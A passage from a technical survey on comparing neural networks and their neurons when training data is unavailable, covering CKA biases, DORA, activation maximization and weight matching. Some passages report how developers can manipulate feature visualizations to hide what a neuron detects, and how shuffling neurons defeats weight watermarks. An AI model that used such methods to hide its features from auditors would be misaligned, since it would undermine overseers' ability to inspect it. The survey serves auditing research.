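where β measures how smooth the neuron's response is. With β = 1 and D = 2, ten times as many inputs cut the error by 68%. With D = 100, they cut it by about 4%. A similarity score is an average over pairs of inputs, and averages are easy to estimate even in a domain where nobody could chart one neuron's full behavior by sampling.

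But the average is always over a particular source of inputs. Xiong and colleagues ran ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet test pictures and on pictures from a different collection, and the variance shrank in much the same way on both. So the score is about as easy to estimate on unfamiliar pictures, but its value may well be different.

### Seeing only some of the neurons

Leaving out neurons biases CKA downward. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied this bias in comparisons between artificial networks and brains, where researchers can record every neuron in the network but only some of those in the brain.

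Suppose a very wide layer carries d equally strong, uncorrelated signals, and each neuron is a random mixture of them. Take N of its neurons and compare them with the full layer on a large number of inputs. The layer is being compared with a part of itself, yet the score is only about

CKA ≈ √(N / (N + d))

For 100 signals, this gives 0.41 with 20 neurons, 0.71 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000.

In real layers, some signals are much stronger than others, and small samples mainly distort the weak ones. Kang and colleagues describe this using the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, which are the main patterns in how the layer's activations vary over the inputs. A strong pattern survives in a small sample of neurons, but a pattern below a certain strength, which depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons, undergoes what they call delocalization: it mixes with the others until the sample's version is almost unrelated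 to the original.

Their correction assumes that the strengths of the patterns in the full population fall off as a power law, and it uses the sample to estimate how steeply they fall. From this, it calculates how much each pattern must have blurred, then searches for the overlaps between the two systems that would produce the observed overlaps after that blurring. In recordings from primate visual cortex, the uncorrected scores were far too low when the number of neurons was modest. The correction can recover only the strongest patterns, and it depends on the power law being roughly right.

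In a comparison with few inputs and few neurons, the first bias raises CKA and the second lowers it. The two biases can partly cancel, but this doesn't make the score easier to interpret.

### Inputs that already resemble each other

Two pictures of a blue sky have similar pixels, so almost any network will give them similar activations in its first layers. This raises the CKA and RSA scores between networks, even though the similarity comes from the pictures.

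In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding noise to all the weights of ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet. On 20 pictures from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have much more in common.

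Their remedy is to subtract the part of each network's table that the inputs' own table predicts. Let K⁰ be the table of dot products between the raw inputs and K the network's table. Then

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the products. α is the ordinary least-squares coefficient, so dK is what remains after fitting K with K⁰. The method then removes any negative eigenvalues from dK, which CKA can't handle, and computes CKA as usual. CKA drops to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, so the pretrained and fine-tuned pair scores higher, as one would expect.

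With only 20 pictures, the small-sample bias probably accounts for some of the 0.99. A larger test on the CIFAR-10 test set is better evidence. Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10, compared each with the ImageNet network, and checked whether the pair scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected either none or 28% of the 50 pairs, depending on how they made the random networks. The corrected version detected all of them. In the last four blocks, both versions detected almost none.

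One objection to the correction is that it removes something two networks really have in common when both preserve pixel similarity. That objection seems right if the question is what information the layers hold, but a feature that random weights also produce shouldn't count for much as evidence of what the networks learned. Comparing every score with the score of untrained networks on the same inputs would resolve many doubtful cases without any correction.

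### A few extreme inputs

The formula for CKA squares the entries of XXᵀ, and the entries are already products of activations, so inputs with very large activations carry enormous weight. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, work out the extreme case. Take two identical copies of a layer's activations on n inputs and, in one copy, move a single input's activations further and further away. CKA falls from 1 toward

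(1 / (n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average ‖xᵢ‖²) · √d

where x is the original activation row of the input that moves and d is the effective number of directions. For 10,000 inputs, a typical x and a d of 25, the limit is 0.0005. The other 9,999 inputs still have identical activations in both copies.

This happens only when the outlier is very far out. In the same example, moving the input's activations in a direction that the layer didn't otherwise use lowers CKA to about 0.7 if the distance is 45 times the typical length of an activation row, and to about 0.05 if it is 200 times. The network's output can stay exactly the same, because the next layer's weights may have no component in that direction.

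Outliers can also raise the score. If the same input dominates both layers, they will look almost identical even if they represent the other inputs differently. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a few dominant inputs had caused the high similarity between the later layers of some very large networks. Researchers had taken that similarity for a property of large networks. Recomputing the score without the inputs that have the largest activations shows whether it depends on them, and takes little compute.

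Even without outliers, CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most, which may not be the ones that matter for a task. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers to score as highly as possible against recordings from monkeys' brains. As the scores rose, they checked how well a decoder could read task information, such as what the monkey was attending to, from the artificial data. There is no general threshold for a good score, because the score at which most of the information was present depended on both the measure and the recordings. For one set of recordings, it ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. For a single measure based on Procrustes distance, 0.5 was enough on one set, while another required more than 0.8.

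### Whether rankings carry over to other datasets

Even if absolute similarity scores depend on the inputs, their order might stay the same when the inputs change. Someone without the training data could then still establish that model A is more similar to B than to C.

Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. On each dataset, they computed linear CKA for every pair of models, giving 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores between every pair of datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores on one dataset typically account for a little under 60% of the variation in the scores on another. The ranking of model pairs is largely the same across datasets, but many individual comparisons differ.

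Similarity scores agreed best between datasets of the same broad kind, such as two collections of everyday objects and scenes. Scores on close-ups of aircraft and on two sets of medical images agreed poorly with those on almost every other dataset. Scores on ImageNet matched those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 less well than one might hope, perhaps because the CIFAR pictures are small. Scores changed little across datasets for pairs of models with very high or very low averages, and varied most for pairs in the middle.

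The training method mattered more than architecture or size. Self-supervised models kept their relative similarities best. Comparisons between models trained on labeled pictures and models trained on pictures with captions were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions ties a model's activations to particular categories, so its similarity to other models changes on pictures outside those categories. Another possible explanation they give is that the layers they used for self-supervised models lie further from the model's final task.

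All the models had been trained on large, varied datasets, and the researchers found that consistency was noticeably different for models trained on less varied data. The study covers whole layers of image models, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons would pair up on different datasets, or how far the result applies to language models.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated units in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events and began with a date. On sentences from novels, its top examples described people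 taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Two annotators looked for a common pattern in sets of the ten sentences that most strongly activated a single unit. Both found one in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. A researcher who used only one collection would have described a unit clearly and confidently, but could have missed its other patterns.

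Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two facts. First, each collection covers such a narrow part of the language that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from BERT's activations. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. Annotators may also have reported some of the patterns by mistake.

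They also looked for words that become steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rises. Between 23% and 30% of word-unit pairs showed such a trend within a single collection, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering text.

However, these units are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not neurons inside an MLP block. No nonlinear function acts on them individually, and random directions produced the illusion just as often. The study is therefore weaker evidence about MLP neurons than its reputation suggests, although Shone and Dunlap list it among the findings that turned researchers away from neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote one particular next word, offers a partial safeguard. It took its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and the top examples for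 each neuron came from at least two parts of it. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

Recent claims that neurons are easy to interpret may also depend on the choice of inputs. Four days after Goodfire published its detailed measurements, testingthewaters asked in a post which prompts and documents they were based on. testingthewaters argued that the purpose of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has seen, so descriptions that hold on familiar text are only a start. The post suggested testing the descriptions on random patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts, and attempts to break a model's safety rules.

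Tigges and colleagues report that an AI model, working from a neuron's description, could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is evidence that the descriptions are good, but it also means that 10 billion tokens of text did not activate the neurons as strongly as possible.

### What a fifth input can do

A comparison between two neurons is exposed to all of this, as a very small example shows. Neurons U and V come from different networks and respond identically to four inputs:

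| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

On the first four inputs, the correlation is exactly 1. On all five, V's average is 0.8. The products of the two neurons' deviations from their averages add up to 2, while the squared deviations add up to 2 for U and 14.8 for V. The correlation is

2 / √(2 × 14.8) = 0.37

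The first four inputs gave no sign of this, and they don't limit how far the correlation could fall. If U had given 4 on the fifth input and V had given −4, the correlation would have been −0.73.

Adding ordinary inputs makes the difference harder to see. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 inputs divided equally among the first four kinds, plus one like the fifth. The correlation is then 0.98, which most researchers would accept as an excellent match. Yet the fifth input could be the watermark the auditor is worried about, which V would detect and U would not.

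A similarity score describes how two networks compare on a particular set of inputs. If those inputs are a random sample, the score also supports limited conclusions about other inputs from the same source. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 independent random inputs and the two neurons never differ noticeably. The auditor can then be 95% confident that they differ noticeably on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that source. The neurons could still behave differently in response to a rare trigger, and the result doesn't apply to inputs from other sources.

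### When other real data will do

Substitute data can be good enough for judging the general similarity of layers. The evidence from image models supports using about 10,000 varied pictures of the same broad kind as the training data. It supports conclusions about which models are more alike, especially when their scores differ widely. It doesn't support assuming that the original data would give exactly the same scores, or ranking models whose middling scores are close together.

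An auditor may not know what the training data contained, so it helps to use several quite different datasets. If A is closer to B than to C on all of them, the same would probably be true on the training data. If the ranking changes between datasets, no single dataset can stand in for the training data, and the change is worth reporting. Running untrained networks with the same architecture on the same inputs shows how much of each score comes from the inputs alone.

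Pairing single neurons takes more care, because the substitute data has to activate them. A neuron that detects a medical term may stay near zero on a collection of novels, and its best match there will reflect the weak activity that remains. It makes sense to check first that both neurons activate strongly on the chosen inputs, and then that the pair stays the same across datasets. Specialized models need data from their own field. For a model for retinal scans, a few thousand scans would be much more useful than a million holiday photographs.

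## Comparing neurons with generated inputs

If no available data strongly activates a neuron, a researcher can generate inputs that do. For images, this requires only the network and some assumptions about what images look like. DORA, short for data-agnostic representation analysis, uses these generated images to measure how similar two neurons are. Researchers can use generated text in the same way for language models, but text is harder to generate.

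### From noise to a picture

Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximization does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. It begins with a picture x of random noise. If f(x) is the chosen neuron's activation, the gradient ∇f(x) has one entry for each pixel value and gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. The picture then takes a small step in that direction:

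x ← x + ε∇f(x)

The number ε sets the size of the step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps for each picture.

Generating an input by gradient ascent can separate what activates a neuron from what merely accompanies it, because the gradient adds only what raises the activation. If most photographs of huskies contain snow, the photographs that activate a neuron most may not reveal whether it responds to the dog or the snow.

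Following the gradient without constraints mostly produces noise. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If changing each one by an invisible amount adds 0.0001 to the activation, the changes together add about 15, although the picture looks the same. Olah and colleagues think the noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit this effect. They trace part of the noise to layers that create checkerboard patterns in the gradient by skipping positions or pooling neighboring values.

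Researchers therefore regularize the search, meaning they favor pictures with more natural structure. One approach penalizes differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the picture at every step, which suppresses noise but also weakens real edges. Another randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the picture before each step. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions then no longer activates the neuron, while a dog's ear still activates an ear detector. Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5%. They also adjusted the picture's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which made coarse structure easier to form.

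The strongest regularizers restrict the search to pictures that a separate image generator can produce. The resulting pictures look the most realistic, but it can be unclear which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

Even a clear picture may show only part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. Another neuron's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

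### Testing two neurons on each other's pictures

Bykov and colleagues call the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron its activation-maximization signals. To find natural signals, which come from a dataset, the researcher divides the dataset into n blocks of d inputs and keeps the input in each block that activates the neuron most. Using several blocks reduces the risk of relying on a single unrepresentative input. For example, the image in the whole ImageNet validation set that most activates the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet18 belongs to the class "dogsled".

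Synthetic signals come from running activation maximization n times, each time starting from different random noise. They can reveal concepts that the dataset lacks. For example, one neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the neuron's top ImageNet photographs are misleading, but its synthetic signals show the concept.

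DORA's Extreme-Activation distance depends on how strongly each neuron responds to the other's signals. Take two made-up neurons, U and V:

| | U's average activation | V's average activation |
|---|---|---|
| On U's signals | 10 | 6 |
| On V's signals | 4 | 8 |

Each row is a vector, r_U = (10, 6) and r_V = (4, 8). The distance depends on the angle between them:

d(U, V) = √((1 − cos(r_U, r_V)) / 2)

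The cosine is (10 × 4 + 6 × 8) / (√136 × √80), or 0.84, so the distance is 0.28. If neither neuron responded to the other's signals, the rows would be (10, 0) and (0, 8), with a cosine of 0 and a distance of 0.71, the largest possible when no activation is negative.

A layer-wise version uses longer rows that contain the average activation of every neuron in the layer, so two neurons are close if their signals produce similar activity throughout the layer.

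An advantage over correlation is that each distance depends on a few inputs that a person can inspect. In ResNet18, the outputs for "zebra" and "lionfish" are close because both respond to black and white stripes. Less obviously, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" are also close, because the natural signals they share contain watermarks.

### How well the distances reflect known concepts

Bykov and colleagues tested the distance on the output neurons of image classifiers, because each of these neurons represents a known class. They compared the distances between neurons with the distances between their class names in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and in Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors based on how people use them. The paper calls this alignment with human judgment, although nobody rated the pictures or the neurons for it.

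They also trained one ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs, with the ten handwritten digits added as deliberate outliers. They computed the distances between its 210 output neurons and ran five standard outlier detectors to see whether the digit neurons stood out. The last column of the table gives the chance that a detector rates a random digit neuron as more unusual than a random photograph neuron, averaged over the five detectors, where guessing would score 0.5. The other columns give correlations with the distances between class names, each averaged over eight networks.

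| Distance | ImageNet networks | CIFAR-100 networks | Finding digit neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Natural signals, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Natural signals, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic signals, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic signals, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

Bykov and colleagues describe the synthetic version as on a par with the measures that use data. This slightly overstates its performance on the class names, where it scores below natural signals in both forms and a little below plain correlation, but it comes close without using any photographs. Results varied between networks, and the layer-wise synthetic score for ShuffleNetV2 was only 0.16.

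The digit test is fairly easy, because white digits on black look nothing like photographs. The choice of outlier detector matters as much as the choice of distance. Depending on the detector, Pearson correlation scored from 0.53 to 1.00, and the pairwise synthetic distance scored from 0.76 to 1.00.

### Watermark detectors in widely used models

Hidden neurons are a more realistic test because nobody knows their meanings in advance. Bykov and colleagues generated five pictures for each of the 512 neurons in ResNet18's last hidden layer, using 500 steps per picture. They then looked at roughly the most unusual 1%. The pictures for neuron 154 contained shapes like Chinese characters.

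To check this, they took 998 ImageNet photographs and added random Chinese characters to a copy of each. Neuron 154's activations separated the two groups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The neurons nearest to it by DORA's distance were also sensitive to the characters.

Four of the 13 outliers in MobileNetV2 also had pictures with Chinese-like characters. In DenseNet121, the first ten outliers included a detector of Chinese characters. A detector of Latin text appeared only after the researchers widened the search to the most unusual 3.5%, and there is no obvious place to stop such a search.

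An unusual neuron isn't necessarily harmful. In CLIP, the strongest of six outliers responded to white backgrounds, and the others seemed to detect rare but legitimate concepts. DORA can also miss a fault that affects many neurons, because those neurons would not be unusual.

The watermark result is still good evidence that generated pictures can lead to a correct hypothesis about a hidden neuron. Confirming the hypothesis required real photographs but not the training data, so an auditor could follow the same procedure with any suitable collection.

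### From one network to two

DORA mainly compares neurons within one layer of one network. It comes closest to comparing networks in a check on fine-tuning. Bykov and colleagues trained DenseNet121 further on chest X-rays, changing all its weights, and then examined the neurons at the same positions. The Latin-text detector's score fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and both text detectors remained outliers. Matching by position wouldn't work for separately trained networks.

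The distance extends easily to separate networks. For neuron U in network A and neuron V in network B, the researcher generates U's pictures with A and V's with B, runs both sets through both networks, and fills in the same four averages. For two layers of 512 neurons with five pictures per neuron, this means generating 5,120 pictures, which takes 2.56 million optimization steps with DORA's settings. Running all the pictures once through each network then gives the numbers for every pair. This also produces a pair of activation matrices with 5,120 rows, so all the matching methods based on correlation apply too. If the searches succeed, each neuron has some inputs that activate it strongly, which substitute data can't ensure.

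Both networks must accept the same inputs. If one takes images 224 pixels on a side and the other takes 64, the images have to be resized, which can destroy fine patterns that the original neuron responded to.

The activation scales must also be comparable. If V's activations were ten times larger, the rows in the example would become (10, 60) and (4, 80), and the distance would drop from 0.28 to 0.06, even though V would still respond to the same things. Dividing each neuron's activations by its average activation on its own signals would remove this effect without requiring any data. The distance in the example would then be 0.27 at either scale.

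A harder problem is that a picture optimized on A can exploit quirks that B doesn't share. If V responds weakly to U's pictures, either V has a different function or the pictures are too specific to A. A strong response is better evidence of a match, because B wasn't used to generate the pictures. Testing the method on a base model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, where most true partners should be known, would show how often it misses them.

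*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) mentions work that applies activation maximization to Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw from it is a slightly different network. The work visualizes how diverse the learned representations are. This is closely related to comparing networks, but visualizing diversity doesn't test whether particular neurons match.

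### What "data-agnostic" leaves in

DORA's synthetic version can compute a distance without a dataset, but it still depends on knowledge about data because its regularizers assume that meaningful pictures are fairly smooth and keep their meaning when slightly shifted or rotated. These assumptions suit photographs, but may suit a detector of fine texture, or a network for scientific images in which exact position matters, much less well.

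Some methods for generating inputs use data directly. Olah and colleagues measured the correlations between colors in the training set to decorrelate the color channels. This dependence on data is minor, since the correlations fit in a three-by-three table and other photographs would probably give similar numbers. Using an image generator as a regularizer creates a much larger dependence, because the generator's own training data shapes every picture.

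Standardization also depends on data. With natural signals, Bykov and colleagues shift and rescale each neuron's activations to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. The synthetic version has no dataset to standardize over, so it uses raw activations. Adding a constant to a neuron's activations then changes its distance from other neurons. If U and V both gave 20 more on every input, their distance would fall from 0.28 to 0.07. Dividing by a neuron's average on its own signals doesn't fix this.

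In ResNet18, the synthetic distances agreed reasonably well with the natural ones, and more optimization steps improved the agreement. It was best when the natural signals came from large blocks of photographs, and so from the extreme end of each neuron's range. Checking this agreement required ImageNet. Bykov and colleagues also chose the number of pictures and steps by comparing the distances with the class names, so the settings depended on some labeled knowledge.

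### Whether the pictures can be trusted

Pictures that strongly activate a neuron may reveal little about how it responds to ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in Inception-V1, where each output neuron corresponds to a known class. They generated a picture for each class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

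Throughout the first two-thirds of the network, the generated pictures scored around 0, meaning that a generated "cat" was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza. Similarity rose in the last third. DORA's experiments used output neurons and late hidden layers, where the problem seems smaller. But Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activity late in the network doesn't show that the activity arose in the same way.

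They also prove a general limit. Suppose someone knows the inputs that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict its activation for other inputs. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

No method can guarantee anything better without more information about the neuron. Knowing that the function is a neural network, or that it never decreases when an input value increases, is not enough.

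DORA can assign a distance of 0 to two neurons that behave very differently on almost everything except the inputs that activate them most. Suppose neurons P and Q both reach their maximum of 10 on the same watermark pictures, but on ordinary photographs P gives about 1 and Q about 9. Both rows of the distance calculation are (10, 10), so the distance is 0.

The theorem is about guarantees, and trained neurons may be better behaved than the worst case. In the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, neurons had most of their effect on later computation when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Matching two neurons on strong activations could therefore cover much of what they do, but only if the generated inputs include all the main causes of strong activations. For neurons whose negative activations matter, the search should cover the lowest activations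 as well as the highest.

Visualizations can also be manipulated deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception-V1 so that its visualizations showed unrelated images, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their method added components that an inspection of the architecture could reveal. Bareeva and colleagues achieved a similar effect through further training, without changing the architecture. In a weapons classifier that wrongly labeled assault rifles as harmless, they made the visualization of the rifle feature show a penguin. The feature still detected rifles perfectly, and the classifier still mislabeled them. Bykov and two other DORA coauthors also co-wrote this paper, which warns auditors against relying on visualizations alone.

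As a defense, Bareeva and colleagues suggest looking at the real pictures that activate the feature most. For the rifle feature, 84% of the pictures that were in the top 100 before or after the manipulation were there both times, and none showed a penguin. For a manipulated spider neuron in another network, the overlap was 56%, but most of the top pictures still showed the right animal. This defense needs suitable data, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that developers can manipulate top natural examples too.

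Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Someone comparing networks would therefore use generated pictures to propose pairs of neurons and other inputs to test them. An auditor with only generated pictures can report a promising match, but should be much more cautious if the developer had a reason to hide something.

### Why text is harder

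Activation maximization works on images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Text consists of tokens, and there is no token 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, so a researcher can optimize the vectors instead of the tokens. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) did this for single neurons. However, an optimized vector may not correspond to any real token. According to *ContextBench* (2025), early methods of this kind had only partial success on smaller models.

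Other methods keep real tokens and use the gradient to suggest replacements. If e_old and e_new are the vectors of the current token and a possible replacement, the estimated change in activation is

(e_new − e_old) · ∇f

The search tries some of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The gradient may not predict the effect of a replacement accurately, because it describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one.

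Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how much this matters for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Among the 1,024 replacements with the best estimates, higher-ranked ones were hardly more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Searches also got stuck easily. Repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the highest value in the reference dataset.

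The paper's own method starts with several independent groups of prompts, built from tokens that the model considers likely. It then replaces tokens in these prompts, choosing some replacements using gradients and drawing others from the model's predictions. This method beat the standard gradient search on 70.4% of 486 features. A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so covering 100,000 neurons would take about three months. These results are for autoencoder features, which may be easier or harder to activate than neurons.

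Gradient searches often produce gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) therefore introduced a search that also rewards fluent text. Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to the standard search lowered activations without making the prompts noticeably easier to interpret. They also found that clearer prompts tended to have higher activations.

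Gibberish is also a problem for comparisons because another model may split the same string into different tokens, which can break the pattern that activated the original neuron. Optimized prompts may also have the same problem as optimized pictures. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that, in two language models, such prompts tended to trigger different internal pathways from natural text.

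### Text written by AI agents

Another way to avoid token-by-token search is to have a model write the text. Tigges and colleagues gave a model descriptions by AI agents, and the text it wrote activated neurons more strongly than anything in their 10-billion-token corpus did.

Written text is useful for comparing two language models because any model can process it, whatever its tokenizer. A writer can also produce varied examples and near misses, which helps with the problem of P and Q. For a neuron that seems to detect JavaScript, the set could include JavaScript, similar code in other languages and essays about JavaScript. If a neuron in another model responds strongly to the first group and weakly to the others, as the original does, that is much better evidence of a match than a shared maximum. The test still covers only the distinctions the writer thought to include.

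The descriptions usually come from data. *NeuronScope* (2026), another system that uses AI agents to explain neurons, starts with passages from a corpus that strongly activate the neuron. The corpus needn't be the training data, but it has to contain something close to what the neuron detects. If a neuron responds strongly only to a rare trigger phrase that the corpus lacks, the agents may describe its weaker responses to other text, and a writer working from that description would probably never produce the phrase. A gradient search can start without a corpus, so it could give the agents their first clues about such a neuron, provided it doesn't get stuck before reaching the phrase.

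## Comparing networks from their weights alone

A network's weights and architecture determine how it responds to every possible input, so someone with two networks can try to compare them without running either. This works very well when one network is an altered copy of the other, but is much harder when the two were trained separately.

### Weight matching

Weight matching pairs neurons that have similar incoming and outgoing weights. Take two made-up networks, each with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

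| | Weight from input 1 | Weight from input 2 | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B1 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| B2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Pairing the neurons by position gives squared differences that add up to 16.71. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives only 0.11, so the second pairing is the better match.

For deeper networks, let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the weight matrices of layer i in the two networks, with one row per neuron. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, describe weight matching as a search for the permutations P₁, P₂ and so on that minimize the distance between A and a reordered B. Squared, and leaving out the biases, this distance is

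Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − PᵢBᵢPᵢ₋₁ᵀ‖²

The inputs and outputs keep their order, because they mean the same thing in both networks.

Each Pᵢ appears in two terms of the sum, once for the layer's incoming weights and once for its outgoing weights, so the layers can't be ordered independently. Suppose a neuron in A sends weights of 5 and 0 to the next layer's two neurons, while its exact counterpart in B sends 0 and 5 because B's next layer is in the opposite order. The squared difference between their outgoing weights, compared entry by entry, is 50, but reordering B's next layer reduces it to 0.

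Finding the best orderings for all layers at once is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Sharma and colleagues therefore use an approximate algorithm from *Git Re-Basin*, a 2023 paper by Ainsworth and colleagues. It holds every layer but one fixed and fills in a table of scores for that layer:

Cᵢ = AᵢPᵢ₋₁Bᵢᵀ + Aᵢ₊₁ᵀPᵢ₊₁Bᵢ₊₁

Each entry is the score for pairing one neuron of A with one neuron of B, calculated as the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score is an ordinary assignment problem. In the example, the better pairing scores 14.5 and the other 6.2. The algorithm repeats this for other layers until no layer's order changes. It can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

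Rescaling also complicates the comparison of weights. Doubling A1's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes, but it raises the squared difference between A1 and B2 from 0.03 to 4.78. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, concludes that comparing weights directly is an unreliable way to tell whether two ReLU networks do the same thing, because of scaling and neuron order. Scaling every neuron's incoming weights to the same length, and adjusting the next layer to compensate, removes the effect of rescaling. Kutomanov does this first, but then compares neurons by which sample inputs activate them, so the full method still needs inputs.

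### Recovering the order of a shuffled copy

Weight matching is easiest when network B is network A with its neurons shuffled, because every neuron in A has an exact copy in B. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) studies this case because shuffling can hide a watermark, a signature that some owners embed in the weights of a chosen layer to prove that a model is theirs. Reading the signature depends on the order of the neurons, so shuffling them makes it unreadable without affecting the model's performance.

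Several obvious ways of restoring the neurons' order failed. Ranking the neurons by the overall size of their weights was fragile, because some neurons' sizes differed by only about 0.00001. The researchers also optimized a single input to the layer so that each neuron would respond differently, but after 1% more training this recovered the positions of only 10% of the neurons. Optimizing a separate input for every neuron worked, but it required so much memory that the recovery tool became larger than the model.

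The method that worked best needs no inputs. It computes the cosine similarity between each neuron's incoming weights in the original and those of every neuron in the shuffled copy, then picks the highest. Even a heavily altered neuron is easy to recognize this way. Adding random noise k times as large as the weights lowers a neuron's cosine similarity with its original to about

1 / √(1 + k²)

which is 0.71 when the noise is as large as the weights themselves. By the formula given earlier for chance correlations, the best of 512 unrelated neurons with 512 incoming weights each would reach only about 0.16.

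De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested nine architectures, shuffling the next-to-last layer of each and altering the network in other ways too. The table gives the share of neurons they returned to the right position in an image classifier (ResNet50), a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) and an object detector (YOLO-v5n):

| Alteration | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 | YOLO-v5n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for 10% of the original training time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
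| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Setting the smallest 99% of the layer's weights to zero | 81% | 95% | 26% |
| Adding noise seven times the weights' standard deviation | 57% | 99.6% | 8% |

Most alterations that made the method fail also severely degraded the network. The noise in the last row, for example, raised ResNet50's error from 24% to 67%. YOLO-v5n was an exception. With 98% of the layer's weights removed, the method recovered only 36% of the positions, but the network's error rose only from 48.7% to 52.6%.

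Cosine similarity ignores the length of the weight vectors. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant therefore leaves the cosine at 1, even though it changes what the network does unless the next layer compensates. The researchers used this kind of scaling to make a model fail to detect a pedestrian. Comparing the lengths of the weight vectors as well reveals the change.

The tests shuffled only one layer, so they avoid the problem of layers whose orders depend on each other. For a copy with every layer shuffled, the method would start at the input, where the order is known, and work forward, because restoring one layer's order also puts the next layer's incoming weights in the right order.

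### Why separate training makes it harder

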